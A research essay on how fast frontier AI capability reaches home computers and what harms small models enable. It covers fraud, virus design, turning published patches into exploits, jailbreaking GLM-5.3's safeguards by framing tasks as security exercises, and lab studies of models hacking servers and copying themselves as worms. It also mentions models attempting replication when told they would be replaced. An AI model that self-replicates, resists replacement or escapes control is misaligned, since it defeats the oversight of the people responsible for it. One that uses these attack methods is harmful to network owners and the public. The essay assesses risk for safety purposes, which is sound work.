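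This is less reassuring about home computers than it sounds, because the "small" experiments were very small. The experiments that found modest gains correspond to about 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, which one chip can perform in under two minutes. The run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would take the same chip four years. Someone who trains for a year on one graphics card therefore gets most of the Transformer's advantage. A method that helps only far above 10^22 FLOP would limit what a single computer could do, but the study covers no innovations after 2023. Its large-scale figures are also shaky. Ho notes that they are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude from runs below 10^18 FLOP.

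The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of the same idea, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. Past that point, they add nothing until compute grows. If real progress worked this way, which nobody has shown, systems trained on a single computer would eventually stop improving until its hardware improved.

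In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes examines a real case of small-scale training from scratch, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it takes three hours on eight data-centre chips and costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. Without the hardware factor, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or slightly less than a factor of 2 a year. At that rate, the gap between one chip and GPT-6 Astra would take about 19 years to close. The breakdown is rough and GPT-2 was a weak model, but I find this case more informative about a home computer than the rates measured on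 large models.

### Borrowed progress

Better data is the largest item in that breakdown. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience, without much hard evidence, that the same is true of the field as a whole. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now use filtered, purpose-written or machine-generated text. Anyone can download a good public dataset, so some of this progress reaches people with one computer. But much of the best data is private, and companies spend billions of dollars on it.

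Some of the data also comes from larger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the model it learned from, for about 3 per cent of the training compute. Scher's estimate counts savings like these as efficiency gains, which he defends on the grounds that people who want to catch up will use whatever models exist. That's reasonable for estimating how fast abilities spread, but misleading for estimating what one computer could do independently. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability but doesn't give access to a higher one. A hobbyist who depends on it can get a dangerous ability only after a bigger project has built a model with that ability and made that model's outputs available.

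The extrapolation also leaves out memory, which is a separate obstacle. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a card with 24 GB can hold a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. By the formula for training compute, the card could train such a model on about 330 billion tokens in a year. It could train a larger model if part of the work moved to the computer's main memory, but training would be much slower. No known model of 1.5 billion parameters is nearly as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

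### Who would find the better methods?

Research on how to balance model size and data shows how hard it can be to find better methods on small machines. In 2020, researchers published a recipe that was wrong partly because they had worked it out on small models, and the correction came two years later. The recipe did about as well as the correct one at the sizes they tested and fell behind only in larger runs. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describes the opposite problem, that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

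This slows discovery, but it protects nobody from a method that a large laboratory has already found and published. It also means that how quickly home computers catch up depends partly on how much research the large projects do. Pausing the large projects would probably slow the catch-up too, though nobody knows by how much. But some important ideas, such as the Transformer, don't need a large budget.

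AI systems may now be speeding up the search. Lee and Kwa report on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page in July 2026 that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. This suggests that engineering has become faster at one company, but it doesn't measure how quickly anyone is finding better training methods or whether those methods would work on one chip.

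Full automation of AI research could shorten the times in the table above much more. Ho thinks a shortage of compute for training and experiments would probably hold this back, but he puts the chance of roughly a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15 per cent. The gap between one chip and GPT-6 Astra is only about three times larger than that. The evidence on scale casts doubt on whether such gains would carry over to small runs, but if they did, most of the times in the table would fall to little more than a year.

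### What would show that the danger had arrived?

The clearest sign that a dangerous system could be trained on a single computer would be a model trained from scratch with less than about 10^22 FLOP, and without data from larger models, that could do what the most worrying frontier models do. For example, it might match Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into computer networks. High scores on popular benchmarks would not be enough, since developers can tune for those. If models matched Mythos 5 with 10^24 FLOP, and then with 10^23, that would give some warning and a much better measure than anyone has now of how fast the required compute is falling.

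A cheaper test would be to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with the methods of 2024 to 2026, in runs of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, which a university could afford. If the newest methods saved as much in these runs as they do in frontier runs, the faster rows of the table would be more plausible, whereas very small savings would support the slower rows.

Neither test would catch the method Byrnes has in mind until somebody had invented it. The first sign of it might be a small system that learns from roughly as much experience as a person gets. A teenager has heard perhaps a hundred million words, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A convincing result of that kind on a toy problem would matter more than another large drop in the cost of training language models. If Byrnes's estimate of the work remaining after that point is right, a few dozen researchers could finish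 it within a year.

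## How soon can frontier capability run on a computer someone owns?

Today's frontier capability will reach home computers once someone publishes a model that matches it and fits on such a machine, since owners can download a model without having to train one. Judging by test scores, this has taken between six months and a year. For long tasks that a model has to carry out alone, the lag is probably closer to two years, though the evidence is much thinner.

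### One graphics card

The main measurement dates from August 2025, when the best gaming card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500. Epoch AI calculated that the card could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with room left for about 8,000 tokens of text. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models small enough for such cards and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

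| Test | What it measures | Lag of models on one card |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite that includes both tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | which of two models' answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent.

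That figure is now over a year old, and Epoch AI's research page, *Open-weight models*, has no newer one for consumer hardware. Epoch's data on individual models allow a rough update using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3. The small model was therefore 10 to 12 months behind, at the slow end of the 2025 range. However, a single model can't establish a trend, and the uncertainty range for its score extends above GPT-5's 150.0, so the true lag could be much shorter.

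### Open models and home models

Most of the best open-weight models need a server, so their lag behind the frontier does not apply to home computers, although people often quote it as if it did. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters and takes up about 400 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is roughly the combined memory of thirteen RTX 5090s. Hardly anyone can run it at home, even though anyone can download it. Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, puts the cost of hardware for models of this class at £30,000 to £40,000.

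Epoch AI's scores for the end of February 2026 show the two gaps side by side:

| Model | What it runs on | ECI score | A closed model that had already passed this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed model | Google's data centres | 156.6 | – |
| Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight model | a well-equipped server | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, a small model | one 32 GB graphics card | 144.9 | o3, April 2025 |

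On these scores, most of the gap between a home computer and the frontier comes from the gap between open and closed models. Moving from the server to the graphics card lowers the score by only about 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For the newer figure, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. This test is lenient, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher outright. The average difference in score between open and closed models, 8 points, is about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

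Two organisations have separately measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, a delay that gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. On AISI's seventy short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI has few such simulations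 and treats them as weaker evidence, but they suggest that open models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but that it was still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

### Why test scores may flatter small models

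Tuning a model to a benchmark is harder when the testers keep the questions private. A 2026 comparison measured how long after the first closed model the first open model passed each score level. The lag was four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones.

Part of that difference may be an artefact of the testing. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Some of the "private" tests had also leaked to particular closed developers. Still, the difference is in the expected direction. The comparison covers open models of every size, and the bias is probably larger for those that fit on one card, because Epoch AI considers small models more likely to be tuned to specific benchmarks.

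Small models also can store fewer facts. According to the notes to Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B beats a 397-billion-parameter model from the company's previous generation on some coding tests, but the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. Comparing the two on coding scores alone would miss those advantages.

All these lags are measured against models on sale. Leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, so home computers lag the real frontier by more than any of these figures.

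### How fast models shrink

The number of parameters a model needs to reach a given score has fallen quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests. For each date, Puri took all the models that had beaten a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35 per cent, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

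Puri's result has three limitations. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the paper, though dated January 2026, mostly describes progress up to the start of 2025. A score of 35 per cent is middling, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52 per cent. And the size Puri tracks can fall just because hobbyists upload more small models, even if the smallest model that reaches 35 per cent stays the same.

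Two other pieces of evidence point to a similar rate. Osman summarises the "densing law", a finding from a study of 51 open models that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months, or falls about elevenfold a year. In a newer example, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash came out seven months after Qwen3-235B and scored within a point of it on the ECI at about a seventh of the size. At tenfold a year, that reduction would have taken ten months.

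One cause is distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on the outputs of R1, its own 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. The distilled model scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, compared with 47 per cent for Alibaba's own version four months earlier, with the same number of parameters. Much of R1's capability could therefore run on a gaming card as soon as R1 was published.

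Other causes show up in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), which follows the most expensive MacBook Pro between May 2024 and May 2026. Its maximum memory stayed at 128 GB throughout, yet the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. (The article calls this a 4.7-fold gain in intelligence, which treats an index as if it were a ruler.)

Mixture-of-experts models made a big difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion parameters but only 5 billion active, generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on the laptop. An older model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, generated 8 to 12. Quantisation also improved. A programmer fitted the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash into 81 GB by storing most of its parameters at about 2 bits each and the more sensitive ones at 8 bits. Better training helped as much as either. Qwen3.6-27B,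 which was trained to reason at length before it answers, takes up 15 GB and scores 46, one point less than the DeepSeek model. These scores are for the uncompressed versions, and a 4-bit copy usually scores 1 to 3 points lower.

Better models have raised the efficiency of local AI more than better chips have. *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (Tunguz, 2026) summarises research showing that the useful work local models do per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

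### Months or years?

The gap between home hardware and data-centre hardware depends on the task and the machine, so differing estimates can both be right. In July 2026 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage put the gap at years, while Epoch AI's figure is 6 to 12 months.

Epoch AI's figure is for short tests on the best gaming card available, and it may overstate the gap for everyday questions. In the research that Tunguz summarises, the best local model matched or beat a frontier model on 71 per cent of ordinary chat and reasoning queries in 2025, up from 23 per cent in 2023. These percentages count ties as successes, and a question that both models can answer does not show which is more capable.

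Agent work is a harder test for local models. Hegghammer, an academic who studies jihadism, runs models on two second-hand graphics cards with 48 GB of memory in total. In October 2026 the strongest model he could run on them at a good speed had 27 billion parameters. He rates it above any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and thinks it could do perhaps 70 per cent of the work he gives to agents, but he can't tell in advance which 70 per cent. He also found that the gap between local and data-centre models widened when agents became common in late 2025. This is one person's experience, but it comes from real use, which the benchmarks don't cover.

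A rough calculation also gives about two years. To fit on one card, a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would have to shrink from 744 billion parameters to about 40 billion, a factor of 19. That would take 15 months if the size needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, and 32 months if it falls threefold. Osman, whose company makes software for running models locally, forecasts late 2027 and calls that conservative. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so by Osman's date a home computer would be about two years behind the frontier.

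Cheaper machines lag further behind the frontier. Osman says that an iPhone can now run a model as good as GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, though he names neither the model nor a test. The longest wait would be for a particular large model to fit on a consumer machine, instead of a smaller equivalent, because the memory in those machines grows so slowly.

Which lag is relevant depends on the danger. The shorter lag applies to dangers that lie in what a model can explain in a few pages. The longer one is a better guide for attacks like those Claude models carried out during tests in 2026, which took 10 to 34 hours of continuous work. UK AISI recorded one of its largest jumps in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If past lags held, an equivalent model would fit on one graphics card between early 2027 and the spring of 2028. However, the institute warns that its results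 don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

### What could widen the gap

Frontier models increasingly get their results by using more computation for each answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Yet the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. A data centre can handle the extra computation much more easily than a home computer can.

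Long reasoning also uses up memory. Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters assumes 8,000 tokens of text. At 20,000 tokens, which some reasoning models average, the working memory for the text grows from under 7 GB to about 15 GB, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. A single card is also slow. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated network attack, which a card writing 50 tokens a second would need 23 days to produce. The real time would be shorter, since agents read much more than they write and reading is faster, but a data centre could run hundreds of attempts in parallel while the card worked through one.

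Memory prices could hold home users back too. In *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, Ackerman (2026) describes a new generation of desktops and laptops built for local models. The best versions have 128 GB of memory, no more than the top MacBook Pro had in 2023. Ackerman names the cost of memory and graphics cards as the main obstacle to getting close to frontier capability at home.

The gap also depends on whether a few companies keep releasing models that people can download. Alibaba made many of the best small models, but it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own servers. If Alibaba and its rivals stopped releasing strong small models, the gap would grow by roughly a month every month, though copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

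## What harm can models on ordinary hardware do?

A model on a home computer can write phishing emails, clone a voice, forge a photograph and run thousands of fake social media accounts. In laboratory tests, a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card has also broken into weakly protected servers and set up working copies of itself there. Most of this harm is serious but limited. Biology is the clearest route from a small computer to a catastrophe, because designing something dangerous may take little compute, though making it still requires a laboratory.

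### Fraud and propaganda

Puri estimated how much hardware it would take to repeat well-known campaigns of deception, including the automated accounts that spread false claims around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. He worked out how many posts, pictures and seconds of cloned speech each campaign would need, then ran each kind of task on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, to measure the work involved. Historical records leave many details open, such as the length of a voicemail, so he repeated the calculation with a range of values.

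A single chip, either the V100 or the M2 Ultra in a 2023 desktop Mac, can handle most of the estimated range for nearly all the disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Ten V100s, which together sell second-hand for thousands of dollars, would cover even the upper estimates for every campaign. Generating text takes especially little compute. A graphics card that generates 50 tokens a second produces over 4 million a day, enough for 100,000 short posts.

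But Puri's simulation measures compute and doesn't test whether the campaigns would work. He assumed that models with under 30 billion parameters were good enough for every task, and concedes that nobody has fully proved this. Some of the experiments he cites support the assumption. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive about politics than a human comparison group. In two others, people spotted fake faces and fake speech from very small models only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, which nobody could run at home. Puri includes it because small open models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking of which answers people prefer, but that ranking doesn't measure skill at deception.

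A fraudster with a convincing fake also needs victims' contact details, accounts that the platforms don't close, and a way to move the money. Crime figures don't isolate what AI adds. Puri cites $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023 and the FBI's view that generative AI was a key driver. The FBI's figure for 2022 was already $2.7 billion, so any effect AI had by 2023 was probably modest.

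The evidence is clearer for fake nude images. DeepNude, a 2019 app that made them from ordinary photographs, used a variant of a lightweight image model called pix2pix. Puri reports that clones of the app are still in use and contribute to sexual extortion. People were causing this harm on ordinary hardware years before frontier models became a common concern.

Puri ran the same measurements on legitimate work, such as transcribing customer service calls and predicting protein structures. Each of these jobs needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of ordinary work.

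### Biological design

Language models take so much training partly because they learn something about nearly every subject. A model that learns only about proteins or DNA, such as AlphaFold 2, can be far smaller. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

Evo, a family of models from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, works much like a language model but predicts letters of DNA. The first version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters. By the usual formula, its training took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned Evo models of this size to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria.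 They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

That virus is harmless to people, and biologists have studied it for decades. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The result shows that a model that would fit on a gaming card can design a working virus, at least when experts choose an easy case and do the laboratory work, but it doesn't show that a model of this size could design a human pathogen.

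In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who use machine learning to look for new drugs, reported that they had set their software to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, on a server in their own office, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of the molecules, and a high score from the software does not establish that a molecule is poisonous.

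In both cases design had become easy, but the later steps were still hard. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that design tools and language models carry different risks for this reason. A design tool is most useful to people who already have the skills to make its designs, and could make the worst harm they can do more severe. A language model can guide people who lack those skills, and could increase the number of people able to do any harm. A home computer can run both kinds of model, though the best language models still need a server.

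### From a published fix to an attack

Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users. Anyone who can read the code can try to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack people who are still waiting for the update. This used to take scarce expertise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026.

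GLM-5.3 was tested on six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public on each release date. It succeeded against all six, each time building a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute.

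Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including building a realistic offline environment, which was much more than the attacks themselves cost. A beginner would have to pay some of that once, and could then attack each new version for the lower price. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. They reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They spent about as much trying to break into Google Chrome as they did on Firefox, but failed.

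According to Cornelißen (2026, *GLM-5.3*), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its parameters for two weeks because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 105 on one test of building attacks, up from 29 for GLM-5.2, which came out about two months earlier.

The delay did little to stop misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but the same techniques failed on protected Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison favours their employer. But Ament and colleagues found something similar. When they described their task as a security exercise, the model did not refuse and no company hosting it objected.

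GLM-5.3 doesn't fit on an ordinary home machine. Cornelißen says it needs at least 217 GB of memory, and the top MacBook Pro has 128 GB. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash comes closer to fitting. *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes software for local AI, describes a version at 3 bits per parameter that runs on machines with 128 GB and keeps 87 per cent of the original's accuracy on one measure, and a 1-bit version that needs about 100 GB and keeps 71 per cent. Ament and colleagues tested only the full model. Their result doesn't carry over to the compressed versions, because a loss of accuracy that hardly shows in a short answer could easily ruin an attack that takes two days and many steps.

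The model's large size offers only a little protection against this particular harm, because far more people can find $1,000 to rent a server than can afford a machine that holds GLM-5.3. Unlike running the model on a home computer, renting a server involves a company that could notice the attack, though none did in these experiments.

### Models that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. An AI worm would carry or fetch a language model and use it to work out how to break into the next machine. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into four parts: getting resources, copying a model's parameters out, running the model on new hardware, and remaining on that hardware. They tested five frontier models on 86 tasks and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although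 the models succeeded at many of the parts. Three studies in 2026 got much further, each by making a different part of the problem easy.

#### A small model on a data-centre chip

The first study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), came from Palisade Research, a non-profit that investigates dangerous AI abilities. The researchers told models to break into a server and set up a working copy of themselves on it, and counted an attempt as a success if the copy answered questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it agreed to try, or 33 per cent. It refused another 11 times, so its success rate over all 59 attempts was 27 per cent. With so few attempts, the margin of error is wide, from about 22 to 47 per cent for the 33 per cent figure.

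The model took control of the server in 28 of the 48 attempts and copied its parameters across in 27 of those, but only 16 of the copies ever ran. Progress between versions was fast. An Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters failed in all 25 of its attempts, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31.

In a separate demonstration, which was run once, Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person instructed the first copy, and each copy passed the instructions to the next. In repeated tests by Air and colleagues, where copies had to launch their successors, two other Qwen models produced a working copy in about 6 per cent of attempts.

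The smaller model's 33 per cent equals the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the two had different tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-5.4's parameters, so it had to install a separate Alibaba model with 122 billion parameters, a much larger load to move and start. Air and colleagues also split the work between two agents for the small models but gave it all to one agent for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same task as GPT-5.4 and succeeded 81 per cent of the time, so the frontier was still well ahead of the smaller model.

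The servers were easy targets. Each had a single, simple weakness and no active defences, and stored login details where an intruder could find them. The model also had the server's address in advance. Air and colleagues think that, outside the laboratory, the hard part would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable chip. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on an A100 with 80 GB of memory. They point out that a compressed copy would fit on a gaming card, but they didn't test whether it could still do the task.

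#### A worm on a company network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute built and released on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network imitated a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, with no human involvement after the start. On average, the worm found the weakness in 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and installed itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. (The paper also gives 73.8 per cent as the share of the network exploited, but this seems to be a share of the 31.3 machines, since 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent.) The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

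Most machines on such a network can't run a language model. When the worm took over one with a suitable graphics chip, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to that machine. The attacker therefore pays nothing for extra computing as the worm spreads. No company can cut off the worm's access to the model, as OpenAI or Anthropic could with their own models.

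Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed models that run on one chip as too weak for this work, because they lose track of long tasks and lack detailed information about particular systems. Guan and colleagues compensated for both weaknesses with ordinary software around the model, which broke the attack into stages, kept notes, supplied technical documents when relevant and made the model abandon failing plans. Individual attacks still failed often, but copies of the worm kept attacking. With this support, the worm used published warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended.

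This result is worrying for defenders because an ordinary worm relies on a fixed set of flaws and stops spreading once people repair them. However, every machine in the experiment had at least one planted weakness, and none had software that actively looks for intruders. The worm's first instance also relied on chips outside the network, which Guan and colleagues assumed an attacker had already taken over. They acknowledge that a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, so the 62 per cent figure can't be used to predict how far the worm would spread in a real company.

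It's also unclear how small a model would be enough. The model behind the worm fits on one 80 GB chip, but such a chip could hold well over 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so the model isn't necessarily small and may be too big for a gaming card.

#### Fifteen television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic, asked whether a worm could work without any data-centre chips. The paper describes several experiments, and news reports that merge them overstate the results.

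In one experiment, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. They split Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, across the boxes because none had enough memory to hold it. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. At that speed, writing a page would take about half an hour, and writing all of the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allows for a simulated attack on a company network would take eight years. People set up this system, and the model didn't spread anywhere.

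The copying took place elsewhere, on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Starting from one of them, the worm had to find the others, copy itself across and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller open models could do many of the steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. GLM-5.2 itself takes up 1.51 TB uncompressed (Newkirk, 2026, *GLM-5.2*), and even at 4 bits per parameter it would need the memory of about 100 TV boxes. A large model therefore spread a small one that probably couldn't have done the same work itself, which hardly counts as self-replication.

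A third experiment tested how well small models can install a model on unfamiliar hardware, where ordinary malware tends to fail. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of device. Its success rate at such tasks was 45 per cent on a first attempt, and between 61 and 84 per cent when later copies could read earlier copies' notes. Advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because the small model couldn't come up with the right questions.

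Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, called the copying experiment "engineered to succeed" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the models and told them to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman themselves call their tests simplified. The launch and the instruction to spread matter little for misuse, since a criminal would do both. The lack of passwords is a bigger weakness in the experiment, but it may matter less in practice, since Kimwolf, a conventional botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected over two million machines, most of them cheap TV boxes.

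None of the three studies showed a small model breaking into cheap devices and then running itself on them. That combination would make a worm independent of data-centre chips, and it is harder than any of its parts.

### Is Anthropic's forecast coming true?

Zhou and Freeman forecast in October 2026 that small models would match GLM-5.2 at these tasks by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate. That deadline is less than four weeks away. Repeating the eight-device experiment with December's best models of 30 billion parameters or fewer would test the forecast directly. The indirect evidence is mixed but on balance suggests that small models will take longer.

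GLM-5.3-Flash supports the forecast. Unsloth reports that it outperforms GLM-5.2, which came out less than three months earlier and has more than twice as many parameters. Several sources find that the size needed for a fixed level of ability falls tenfold each year, and this drop was faster. But GLM-5.3-Flash still has 320 billion parameters. At the tenfold rate, reaching 30 billion would take about another year, until the autumn of 2027.

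The forecast could still be right about the narrower skill of copying a model onto a new device. Small models catch up sooner in programming than in general knowledge, and installing software is mostly programming. In Palisade's tests, a 27-billion-parameter model had completed the whole sequence by May, though on servers where installation was easier than on a TV box. Small models could therefore meet the forecast by the end of 2026, although that date looks early, and they would be doing so on devices without passwords.

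All three studies used machines that the researchers had set up for the purpose, so none is evidence that an AI worm has spread outside a test. They also tested only whether models could spread when told to, not whether they would try unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, though the models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. Other researchers have provoked attempts by giving a model a reason to replicate, for example by telling it that it would be replaced. For now, a worm is more likely to come from a person who wants to release one than from a model acting on its own.

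### Which of these harms could become catastrophic?

These harms can be sorted by what makes them grow. Each fraudulent email needs a little computing and a new victim, so the damage grows roughly in proportion to the criminal's effort. A computer worm spreads by using the machines it has taken over. A pathogen multiplies inside the people it infects and needs no computer after its release.

| Harm | Computing it needs in late 2026 | What else limits it | Plausible worst case |
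|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, fake images and propaganda | one home computer | victims, accounts and ways to move money | heavy losses spread over many people |
| Attacks on newly fixed software | a rented server and about $1,000 per attack | how fast updates reach users | mass theft of files and passwords |
| AI worm | data-centre chips, stolen or rented | the number of weakly protected machines with enough memory | billions of dollars in damage and a long clean-up |
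| Pathogen designed with AI | from one chip to a small cluster | laboratory skill, equipment and materials | a pandemic |
| AI system that escapes human control | unknown | the ability to keep money and machines while people try to shut it down | permanent loss of control |

Models on ordinary hardware can help people commit sexual extortion, steal passwords and produce propaganda. Sexual extortion can devastate a victim, but the harm doesn't spread from one victim to the next. The harm from stolen passwords is also serious but limited, though they can lead to worse attacks if they belong to somebody who runs a power grid or a hospital. The harm from propaganda is harder to judge because its effect on an election is so difficult to measure.

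Past worms indicate the possible scale of the third. In 2017 WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Neither used AI, and both exploited a flaw for which a fix had been available for months. A worm that can read about new flaws and adapt to each machine could strike before most organisations had installed a fix, and could return after they had. Repeated attacks of this kind would be worse than NotPetya, but people could still disconnect, wipe and rebuild their machines.

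A worm that ran on cheap devices would spread more slowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would take a day or more. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, it would grow from one device to two million in about nine weeks. Two million TV boxes could run about 133,000 copies of a model like Gemma 4, but their combined computing power would only be about that of 40 Nvidia H100 chips. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, anyone can rent that many chips for $2,400 to $3,900 a day. Such a worm would therefore be a very poor way to get computing power, and its attraction would be that nobody could switch it off.

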